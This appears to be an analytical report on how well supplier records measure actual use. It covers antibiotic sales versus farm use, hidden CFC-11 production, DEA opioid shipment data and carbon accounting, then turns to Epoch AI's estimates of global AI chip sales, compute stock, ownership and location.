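The EU decided to collect use data by species because sales data couldn't show where exposure to antibiotics was highest. Countries had to begin reporting on cattle, pigs, chickens and turkeys in 2024. They must add sheep, goats, farmed fish, horses, rabbits, ducks and geese in 2027, and dogs, cats and fur animals in 2030. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so the 2024 reports covered 2023.

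Many countries had never collected data on antibiotic use in animals before. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ESUAvet annual report* page, the figures for 2023 were not complete or accurate enough to publish quantities. The next report gave each country's tonnage, but the agency still doesn't treat the data as a basis for EU-wide totals by species.

In the second collection, 22 of the 29 countries supplied data for all the species and age or production groups that the law requires, but coverage remained poor. The countries with at least 90 percent coverage held 51 percent of the EU's pigs by weight, 35 percent of its turkeys and 34 percent of its chickens. The share for pigs had fallen from 56 percent the year before, and Belgium's pig herd is about large enough to account for most of that drop. France's data covered only 19 percent of its antibiotic use in cattle. Poland sold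 732 tonnes of antibiotics for food-producing animals, more than any EU country except Spain, but recorded only 46 tonnes of use.

Legal duties to report have been much less effective for use data than for sales data, partly because so many people must report use. In 2024, 17 countries got use data only from vets, while others also relied on pharmacies, feed mills or farmers. Ireland could not report use in cattle until its national electronic prescription system started in January 2025.

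Britain relies on voluntary reporting of antibiotic use, but its coverage is better than much of the EU's in sectors with strong industry bodies. Broadfoot says coverage is above 85 percent in most food-producing sectors. Beef and sheep farming are the main exceptions, even though the industry launched a recording system in 2022 and promoted it heavily. Farmers and vets attribute the low coverage to a lack of time and money, weak incentives and worries about sharing data. British regulators now have the power to make reporting compulsory.

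### What national totals can support

Sales totals are good evidence of large changes over several years. British sales have fallen 56 percent since 2014, and farm records show that use in pigs has fallen 69 percent since 2015. An error of 10 percent in either figure would not change the conclusion that use fell. Broadfoot also cites a statistically significant association between falling sales and less frequent detection of multi-drug-resistant *E. coli* in healthy British pigs and poultry.

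Sales are a much less reliable guide to changes in use from one year to the next, and a small annual rise in sales could easily accompany a fall in use. Between 2023 and 2024, sales fell 8 percent in Italy and recorded use fell 9 percent. In the Netherlands, sales rose 4 percent while recorded use fell 3 percent. In Denmark, sales rose 11 percent but recorded use rose only 1 percent, although officials assumed that the rise in sales reflected a greater need for treatment. In Spain, sales rose 6 percent and recorded use rose 19 percent.

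Sales data also show fairly well which drug classes a country uses most. Penicillins and tetracyclines were the best-selling classes in the EU in 2024, and they were also among the most common in the use data for all four species. The exact shares may be less reliable. In the French comparison, the sampled pig farms had 48 percent less exposure to sulphonamides in 2010 than the sales data implied, and 36 percent less to tetracyclines.

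Statistical evidence supports the warning against ranking countries by sales. Merle and Meyer‐Kühling found that the share of pigs and poultry in a country's livestock and the density of its animals together explained just over half of the variation in sales between European countries. Identifying heavy users requires records for each farm. British pig farmers use such records to compare themselves with similar farms, and Broadfoot believes this helped reduce their antibiotic use. Explaining why a farm uses antibiotics requires more detail, such as the type of disease, which VetStat records with each livestock prescription.

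## Have supplier records exposed hidden use of other products?

Most of the gap between antibiotic sales and use comes from stocks, waste and clerical errors. Makers and buyers of some other products have had strong reasons to hide their activity, and supplier records have only sometimes exposed it. Governments declared almost no production of one ozone-depleting gas while factories were making tens of thousands of tonnes of it a year, which scientists discovered by sampling the air. American records of opioid shipments did show where suspicious quantities of pills were going, but the agency that held them was slow to act.

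### A banned gas in the atmosphere

CFC-11 is a synthetic gas that manufacturers once used widely in insulating foam, refrigeration and aerosol cans. It damages the ozone layer, and under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to end its production by 2010.

The treaty tracks each country's use through its supply. UNEP's *Article 1*, the UN Environment Programme's page of treaty definitions, sets out the calculation:

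production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used up in making other chemicals

consumption = production + imports − exports

Consumption here is closer to a measure of sales than of use. It includes gas as soon as a factory makes it or a country imports it, even if the gas then sits in a tank for years. It excludes gas inside manufactured goods, so importing refrigerators insulated with CFC-11 foam does not add to a country's consumption. Governments supply every number in the formula, so the total omits any output that a factory hides from its own government.

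Air samples provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. The upper atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, so:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used an average lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11, so about 1.7 percent of the gas in the atmosphere is destroyed each year. From 2002 to 2012 its concentration fell by about 0.85 percent a year, so new emissions were replacing roughly half of what was destroyed. By 2015–2017 the concentration was falling by only about 0.4 percent a year, so emissions were replacing roughly three-quarters. A fuller model gave estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, although countries had reported production close to zero since 2006.

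Some emissions were expected because old foam leaks CFC-11. About 1.5 million tonnes of the gas made before 2010 remain in foam, cooling equipment and landfills, according to *CFC-11*, UNEP's overview of the episode. But old foam could explain the measurements only if the share leaking each year had doubled in 15 years, which Montzka and colleagues considered improbable. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the gas in the 1970s, yet American emissions were falling. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions.

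The distribution of CFC-11 in the atmosphere also pointed to a new source. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 percent. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia. The most likely explanation was unreported production of CFC-11.

Finding out who was responsible was harder, because a global average doesn't show which country emissions came from, let alone which factory. Scientists needed stations close enough downwind to detect individual plumes. Researchers used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to attribute at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). Nobody could locate the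 rest because too few stations cover other regions, according to UNEP.

Evidence collected in China was mixed. More than 85 percent of the Chinese foam companies surveyed by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, confirmed using CFC-11, according to its *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*. But Chinese government inspections in late 2018 and 2019 found only small amounts of production compared with the rise in emissions.

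The hidden production was probably much larger than the rise in emissions, because foam traps the gas and releases it over decades. UNEP estimates that hidden production totalled 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes over 2007–2019. For comparison, world production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. UNEP also estimates that the hidden production began around 2007, six years before emissions visibly rose and eleven before anyone announced it.

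CFC-11 emissions fell quickly once the problem was public. In November 2018, six months after the first paper appeared, the treaty's members asked their scientific panel for a report through UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*. China tightened enforcement and introduced new laboratory tests for CFC-11 in products. Global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 level. Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the drop, which came too early for the pandemic to explain it.

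However, some producers may have stopped before the news broke. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, found that eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals, which factories can release while making CFC-11, fell in about 2016 and 2017. They estimate that the episode will delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years, assuming countries comply from now on.

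Air sampling still leaves gaps. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's summary of the latest full assessment, reports that the uncertainties are too large to determine whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped. It also reports that emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, are up to eight times higher than expected. Regional measurements accounted for only about 43 percent of HFC-23 emissions in 2023, according to UNEP.

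Official consumption figures can also miss lawful uses, even if every producer reports honestly. The treaty exempts gases that factories use up in making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of the amount produced would escape. They now project 3.6 percent for 2024–2100 if nothing changes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

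### Opioid shipments, pharmacy by pharmacy

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has far more detailed records than those kept under the ozone treaty. Manufacturers and distributors of opioid painkillers must report their sales to its Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). Each record lists the seller, the buyer, the drug, the quantity and the date. The buyer is usually a particular pharmacy or hospital, so the records don't show which patients received the drugs.

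The public saw these records in detail only in 2019, after the *Washington Post* and the owner of West Virginia's *Charleston Gazette-Mail* won access in court. The records showed that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, with annual shipments rising from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion. Shipments averaged about 36 pills per person per year nationwide, about 66 in West Virginia, and more than 200 in the state's Mingo County.

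Individual pharmacies stood out even more. Using federal shipment records, Eric Eyre of the *Gazette-Mail* had already reported in 2016 that distributors sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people. That was more than patients in the whole county could plausibly have needed.

An unusual total can have an innocent explanation, though. Charleston County, South Carolina, also received far more pills than expected for its population, because a mail-order pharmacy there serves veterans elsewhere. Chip sales to cloud firms raise the same problem, since the firms' customers may be the ones using the chips.

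The DEA had these records while the epidemic was growing. It also sets how much of each opioid manufacturers may produce, and it raised the limit for oxycodone roughly fivefold between 2002 and 2013. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the agency had been slow to respond and had not used its data or its strongest enforcement powers effectively. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the DEA did little analysis of ARCOS to look for new problems, and recommended that it use algorithms to find suspicious patterns. Investigators had mostly used the records to support cases they already had.

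Distributors could not do this screening for the DEA, even though the law required them to report suspicious orders, because each knew only its own sales to a pharmacy. A pharmacy could buy a moderate amount from each of several distributors, and only the DEA could add up the total. In 2018 the agency began telling distributors how many others supplied a given customer, and Congress then required it to share the quantities as well. A cloud firm would find it equally hard to assess an AI developer that also rents from other cloud firms.

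Enforcement was weak even against companies the agency had caught. McKesson, one of the largest distributors, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 over similar failures. In 2016 Congress made it harder for the DEA to suspend a company's shipments immediately. ARCOS had its largest effect in court, where states and local governments used it as evidence against the industry. Years after the pills had shipped, McKesson, two other distributors and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion.

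### Counting carbon twice

National carbon accounts rarely expose a culprit, but they have a routine procedure for catching errors. Countries estimate the carbon dioxide they release from burning fuel in two ways and then compare the results. The supply-side method, which the UN's climate science panel calls the reference approach, starts with the fuel available to the country:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − fuel for international ships and aircraft − increase in stocks

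Analysts convert this amount of fuel into energy and then into carbon. They subtract carbon that ends up in products such as plastics and asphalt, allow for the small share that doesn't burn, and multiply by 44/12, the weight of carbon dioxide relative to the carbon in it. Unlike the ozone treaty's formula, this one accounts for changes in stocks.

The use-side method, called the sectoral approach, multiplies the fuel burned in power stations, factories, vehicles and homes by an emission factor for each, then adds up the results. It shows which activities cause the emissions, so governments use it for their official totals and keep the supply-side figure as a check.

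Suppose a country mines 50 million tonnes of coal, imports 30 million, exports 10 million and adds 5 million to its stockpiles. Its apparent consumption is 65 million tonnes. If its power stations and factories report burning 63 million, the gap is about 3 percent. According to the climate panel's 2006 guidelines, the gap is typically 5 percent or less, but the UN asks countries to explain any difference above 2 percent in its reporting tables, so this country would have to look for the missing 2 million tonnes. Factories might have built up stocks of their own, or small users might be missing from the survey. The two methods might also use different energy contents for the same coal.

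A small gap between the two calculations is weaker evidence than it seems, because both often draw on the same national energy statistics. If a mine reports too little coal and the statistics office lowers its figures for coal use to match, the two totals will agree but both will be too low. The comparison between Danish antibiotic sales and use has the same weakness.

China's energy data show how large the errors can become. Dabo Guan and colleagues found in 2012 that China's emissions for 2010 were 1.4 billion tonnes higher when calculated from provincial energy statistics than from national ones, a difference about as large as Japan's annual emissions. In 2015 China revised its figures for past coal consumption upward, by as much as 17 percent in some years, after an economic census counted users and found gaps in the earlier data.

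### What decided whether anyone found out and acted

Detailed records let investigators trace a suspicious total to specific companies. The DEA could use ARCOS to identify the pharmacy in Kermit and every company that supplied it, while the scientists tracking CFC-11 could trace about half the increase only to a large region of China. If the DEA had collected only national sales figures, it would have seen opioid use rising without knowing where to send an inspector.

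However, even perfect records of declared sales omit undeclared ones. As prescription opioids became harder to get, many users turned to heroin and illegally made fentanyl, which no distributor reports to ARCOS. Pill shipments fell while overdose deaths kept rising. Death records revealed the change, just as air samples revealed the hidden CFC-11. Physical checks on data centres might similarly reveal chips that are missing from sales records.

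The speed of the response depended on who could see the evidence and who felt obliged to act on it. The ozone treaty has no inspectors of its own, but its members' declarations and the air measurements were both public, so scientists could compare them and governments had to answer for the difference. The DEA had inspectors, legal powers and better data, but it kept the detailed records to itself, so outsiders could not see what it was missing. When reporters got the files, they published the main patterns within days. Chip sellers would probably insist on similar secrecy for their customer lists, in which case the regulator would have to search the records for anomalies itself.

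## How are chip sales turned into an estimate of the world's AI compute?

Most designers of AI chips don't publish how many they sell, so outsiders start from revenue. Epoch AI divides each company's revenue from AI chips by an estimated price per chip, then converts the resulting count into H100-equivalents (H100e). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the designers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

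Nvidia's chips account for about two-thirds of the estimated total, and Epoch AI's counts of its Hopper and Blackwell chips were within about 15 percent of the company's own. There is less evidence to support the estimates for other designers. Epoch AI's initial estimate of sales of one Amazon chip was nearly twice the number Amazon later disclosed.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

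For each chip model, the calculation is:

chips sold = compute revenue × share from hardware × share from this model ÷ price per chip

H100e = chips sold × (the model's 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's 8-bit speed)

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and divides it into compute and networking. Networking covers the switches and cables that connect chips, so Epoch AI leaves it out. The compute figure includes some software and cloud services, but these brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue.

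Next, Epoch AI divides the hardware revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish this split, but its executives discuss it in detail when they present quarterly results. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, whose successor is Blackwell. In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue, about a third of its data-centre total. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue.

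Prices are harder to establish because they vary by customer, and reports often don't say whether a price covers a chip or a whole server. Published estimates for the H100 run from about $20,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI uses $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

Most Blackwell chips reach buyers in racks of 72, which makes the price of one chip even less clear. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of GB200s, the first widely sold Blackwell version, costs $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. Part of that pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and part may go to other companies that supply components or assemble the rack. After allowing for both, Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per chip and calls the width of this range "somewhat unprincipled".

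### One quarter in numbers

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to Converge Digest. A summary by VectorShift lists $8.2 billion of that as networking revenue, which leaves $43 billion for compute. If 97 percent of the compute revenue came from hardware, Nvidia's revenue from chips and servers was $41.7 billion.

The GB300, an upgraded Blackwell, made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue that quarter. Epoch AI's estimates of spending on each chip imply that Hopper's share of the total had fallen to roughly 5 percent. The table uses the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges.

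| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $26.4 billion | $43,000 | 610,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 million |
| GB200 | $13.2 billion | $37,000 | 360,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 million |
| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $25,600 | 80,000 | 1 | 0.1 million |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million | | 2.5 million |

The estimate depends much more on chip prices than on how revenue is split between chip generations. The total would range from 2.2 million H100e if every price were at the top of its range to 2.8 million if every price were at the bottom. Doubling Hopper's share of revenue to 10 percent would lower the total by about 2 percent.

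Nvidia's financial quarters end a month later than calendar quarters. To compare chip designers over the same periods, Epoch AI assumes that each company sold chips at a constant rate within a financial quarter and reassigns the sales to calendar quarters. This makes the estimated timing of sales slightly less accurate when sales are growing quickly or a new chip is replacing an old one.

### Checking the result against Nvidia's own count

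In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to test such estimates. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives different numbers for the same chips:

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +7.5% |
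| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both generations | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | About 10.7 million | About 11.5 million | −7% |

The combined chip count looks very accurate because the undercount of Blackwell chips nearly cancels the overcount of Hoppers. The errors cancel less well in H100e, since each missing Blackwell counts as much as 2.5 surplus Hoppers. The 7 percent error is small for a world total, but it amounts to 800,000 H100e, which is enough hardware for many frontier training runs at once.

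The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI chose its prices partly to fit Huang's statement. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a bug in January 2026 that had made its code use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, and the count returned almost to its original value.

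Huang also said that Nvidia earned $100 billion from those 4 million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. Rounding could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI may also have counted some revenue from server parts, software or a cheaper chip called the L40 as Hopper revenue, or attributed too little revenue to other chip generations.

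Rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell gap as easily. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and Huang's total of 6 million counted dies. Epoch AI's count would have been about 5 million dies.

Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. But the revenue from its 300,000 surplus Hoppers would pay for only about 210,000 more Blackwell chips, less than half the shortfall. Its Blackwell prices may also be too high. To get 3 million chips from the revenue in its model, the average price would have to be about $33,000 instead of $39,000. A larger share of cheaper Blackwell versions could lower the average, but some of those are also slower, so the compute total would rise by less than the chip count.

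Later versions seem to have barely narrowed the gap. A subsequent Epoch AI analysis counted 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. Its spending and price estimates imply that Nvidia sold roughly 800,000 of these chips in November and December. That leaves about 2.6 million through October, still 13 percent below Nvidia's figure.

### Weaker evidence for the other designers

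The other designers matter less to the total, but together they supply a third of it. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart that appears to use Epoch AI's data, gives these sales for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | Sales, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Where Epoch AI's estimate starts | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | Reported compute revenue | Price per chip |
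| Google | 976,000 | Broadcom's AI revenue | Price and mix of TPU versions |
| AMD | 226,000 | Revenue that also includes CPUs | AI chips' share of revenue |
| Amazon | 221,000 | A company statement on Trainium2 | Older and newer chips |
| Huawei | 132,000 | Analysts' unit counts | Disagreement between analysts |

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI starts with Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 financial year. Its executives have said that custom AI chips make up about 65 percent of its AI revenue, or about $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google, partly by comparing it with the growth in Google's capital spending.

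TPUs had no market price to look up, because Google was their only direct buyer. Epoch AI instead estimates what each version costs to make, adding up the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, and then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The TPU v7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. At a 60 percent margin, Google would pay about $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. Epoch AI considers margins from 50 to 65 percent plausible, which would put the price between $10,000 and $14,300. The same revenue would imply 43 percent more chips at the lowest price than at the highest.

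The mix of TPU versions can matter even more. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a v5e cost about $2,700 and provided 0.2 H100-equivalents (H100e) of compute, while the newer v6e cost about $4,100 and provided 0.93 H100e. A billion dollars would buy about 73,000 H100e of v5e chips or 229,000 H100e of v6e chips. After experts said that Google switches versions faster than Epoch AI had assumed, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36 percent, although its estimate of the number of chips rose only about 5 percent.

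Broadcom's growing list of customers makes Google's purchases harder to isolate. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says that the company is also increasing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. An error in dividing the revenue among these customers would change the estimated number of TPUs.

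Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips is the clearest case of an estimate going wrong. Epoch used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two data centres built for Anthropic held about a million of the chips at the end of 2025, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips that was. In January 2026 it published a total of about 2.5 million and wrote that it was "relatively confident" that the true number exceeded 2 million.

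In February Amazon said that just over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI lowered its estimate to match, cutting about 730,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 4 percent of the world total. The mistake came mainly from the guesses about market share. If the two sites held almost 80 percent of all Trainium2 chips, a million chips there would imply about 1.3 million worldwide, close to Amazon's figure.

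Even with Amazon's statement, the number of its other chips is uncertain. Estimates of how many older Trainium and Inferentia chips it deployed in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million. Each has only about 30 percent of a Trainium2's rated speed, so even a million would make up no more than about a fifth of Amazon's total. Epoch AI's February 2026 method for Amazon left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

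AMD reports a single data-centre revenue figure that includes both its AI chips and its ordinary server processors. It has disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters from product launches and executives' comments. For the second quarter of 2025, it could narrow AI chips' share of data-centre revenue only to between 25 and 40 percent.

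For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' chip counts, which differ widely, instead of using a revenue model. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would make about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, although it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and gives a 90 percent interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Commerce Department's count would amount to about 150,000 H100e at most, so the interval is too narrow to cover the disagreement between sources.

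The Chinese designer Cambricon publishes better unit counts than most of its much larger rivals. In its annual report, it reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves around 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip. That chip's speed is less certain, but Epoch AI estimates it at 0.26 H100 equivalents, which puts the 2025 sales at only about 29,000 H100 equivalents.

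### How wide the errors are

In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals, the top is about twice the bottom, and each end is within a factor of roughly 1.5 of the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Trainium estimates, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. A disclosure from Amazon has since made the Trainium2 total fairly reliable, but the estimate of how that total is spread over time is still rough.

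The intervals for Nvidia are narrower than most. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2023, with an interval of 356,000 to 501,000. For the first quarter of TPU v6e sales, in 2024, the interval was 16,000 to 72,000 chips. Estimates are especially uncertain when a designer introduces a new chip, because a small mistake about when production started can change the first quarter's count severalfold.

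If Epoch AI's price for a chip is 15 percent too high, it undercounts that chip in every quarter, so adding up many quarters doesn't remove the error. An error in Broadcom's assumed profit margin also persists in the total. Timing errors mostly disappear from the cumulative total, since a chip assigned to the wrong quarter still counts once.

The total also leaves out some chip designers. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell up to 250,000 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100. Epoch AI doubts that it did, and even 250,000 would have added only about 1 percent to the world total.

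### The world total and how fast it is growing

More than half of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The two figures match by coincidence, because powerful new chips offset weaker ones. Nvidia sold about half of the chips but more than 66 percent of the computing power. These totals cover chips delivered to buyers, including some not yet installed.

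Epoch AI last updated its sales database on 24 November 2026. Its general overview, revised the same month, gives totals only to the end of 2025. Sales since then have probably doubled the stock. The five designers in Voronoi's chart sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Extrapolating from that quarter, if quarterly sales continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, the five would have sold another 22 million by the end of September 2026, for a total of roughly 40 million.

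At 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 for the period since 2024, new capacity doubles about every nine months:

doubling time = 12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 9 months

In 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s, quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. It may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from its next chip, Rubin, by July 2026.

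Epoch AI's other growth rates differ from this one because they measure different things. Its earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year, for example, describes growth in the cumulative stock since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

The growth comes from both higher spending and better chips. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, buyers spent about 63 percent more on AI chips in 2025 than in 2024, after inflation, and got 91 percent more performance per dollar. Much of that improvement came from the switch to Blackwell.

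Growth can vary widely from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because a larger share were powerful models. That is also about double Google's figure for the end of 2025, so almost all the growth over those three quarters came in the last one. A regulator looking at only one or two quarters could easily mistake a new product for a change in the trend.

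### Why rated speed is an imperfect unit

A chip's rated speed is how fast it would run if its arithmetic circuits were always busy, but software, memory and connections to other chips all affect how much work it does. Prices suggest that buyers take this into account. AMD's MI300X has a rated speed of about 1.3 H100e. In 2024 it sold for around $12,500, or $9,500 per H100e, while Nvidia charged about $28,000 for an H100. Nvidia's market power probably explains part of the difference, but buyers may also have expected less useful work from AMD's chip than its rated speed implied.

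The H100 and H200 use the same processor, as the Institute for Progress points out, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 has 80. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes, so it would fit on one H200 but need two H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory could add about $4,000 to the price.

Memory matters most for inference. A language model produces one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for each one, so they can spend much of their time waiting for data. In training, chips process many tokens together and use each parameter many times after reading it, so arithmetic speed is more often the limit. Epoch AI therefore considers conversions to H100e most accurate for training, which makes the unit better suited to monitoring training than to estimating how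 many people the world's chips could serve.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, tries to correct for this. It is the source of the 4.6-fold figure for yearly growth in capacity for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Because 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, agent capacity per H100e rose by nearly 80 percent. An analyst who relied on H100e would have missed more than half of the growth in total agent capacity.

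Instead of H100e, Epoch AI sometimes uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. For most chips the choice of measure makes little difference, because halving the bits doubles the speed. But the GB300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers, so it counts as nearly four H100s by total processing performance and only 2.5 by 8-bit speed. Measured by total processing performance, the compute sold in 2025 was about 3.1 times that of 2024, compared with 2.7 times in Epoch AI's H100e estimate. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers would get no benefit from the GB300's extra 4-bit speed.

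## Where do the chips go, and how many are missing from the records?

Five American companies own about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and about 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Researchers infer ownership mainly from company disclosures and location mainly from customs records. Both methods work fairly well for the largest buyers. They are much less reliable for chips moved after the recorded sale, including those smuggled to China, which probably make up a few percent of the world total.

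### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by dividing each designer's sales among the buyers. TPUs are easy to assign because Google bought nearly all of them. Nvidia has many customers, so Epoch AI works out their shares from Nvidia's comments to investors, customers' capital spending, analysts' estimates, press reports of large orders and its own research on big data centres.

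By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or a quarter of the total. TPUs made up almost 4 million of those, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

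Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American firms. Epoch AI can identify many of their purchases from the chip model alone, because Nvidia and AMD designed some chips, such as Nvidia's H20, to comply with American export limits, and nearly all of those went to Chinese buyers. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's AI compute, at least by rated speed.

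The ownership estimates list rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. The estimates also don't show where the chips are, since American companies often build data centres abroad. A significant minority of the world's compute is in an "Other" category that includes smaller owners. Some of the chips counted may not have reached their owners yet, because chip designers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server maker.

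Errors in these estimates tend to be correlated. If Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips is too low, its figures for all of Nvidia's large customers will probably be too low. Epoch AI therefore warns that one company may clearly own more Nvidia compute than another even if their intervals overlap. A regulator could trust the ranking of owners more than the exact amounts.

### Which countries the chips are in

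Epoch AI released a second dataset in October 2026 that uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up. It puts 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

Data on known AI supercomputers give a similar American share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance in one such dataset, while China had 15 percent. But such datasets miss many machines. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because information about China's computing infrastructure is limited.

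Customs records cover far more shipments but have no category for AI chips. Officials classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. Nvidia puts its servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. Both codes also cover other computer equipment. World Trade Atlas, a trade analysis site, notes that such codes don't distinguish AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

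Import totals under the trade code for processors can be misleading. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, world imports under this code fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023, even though sales of AI chips grew several-fold in 2023. The code also covers processors for phones, cars and many other products. Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea were among the largest importers. The United States had a fairly small share, but American buyers probably receive most of their AI chips already installed in servers, which have a different code.

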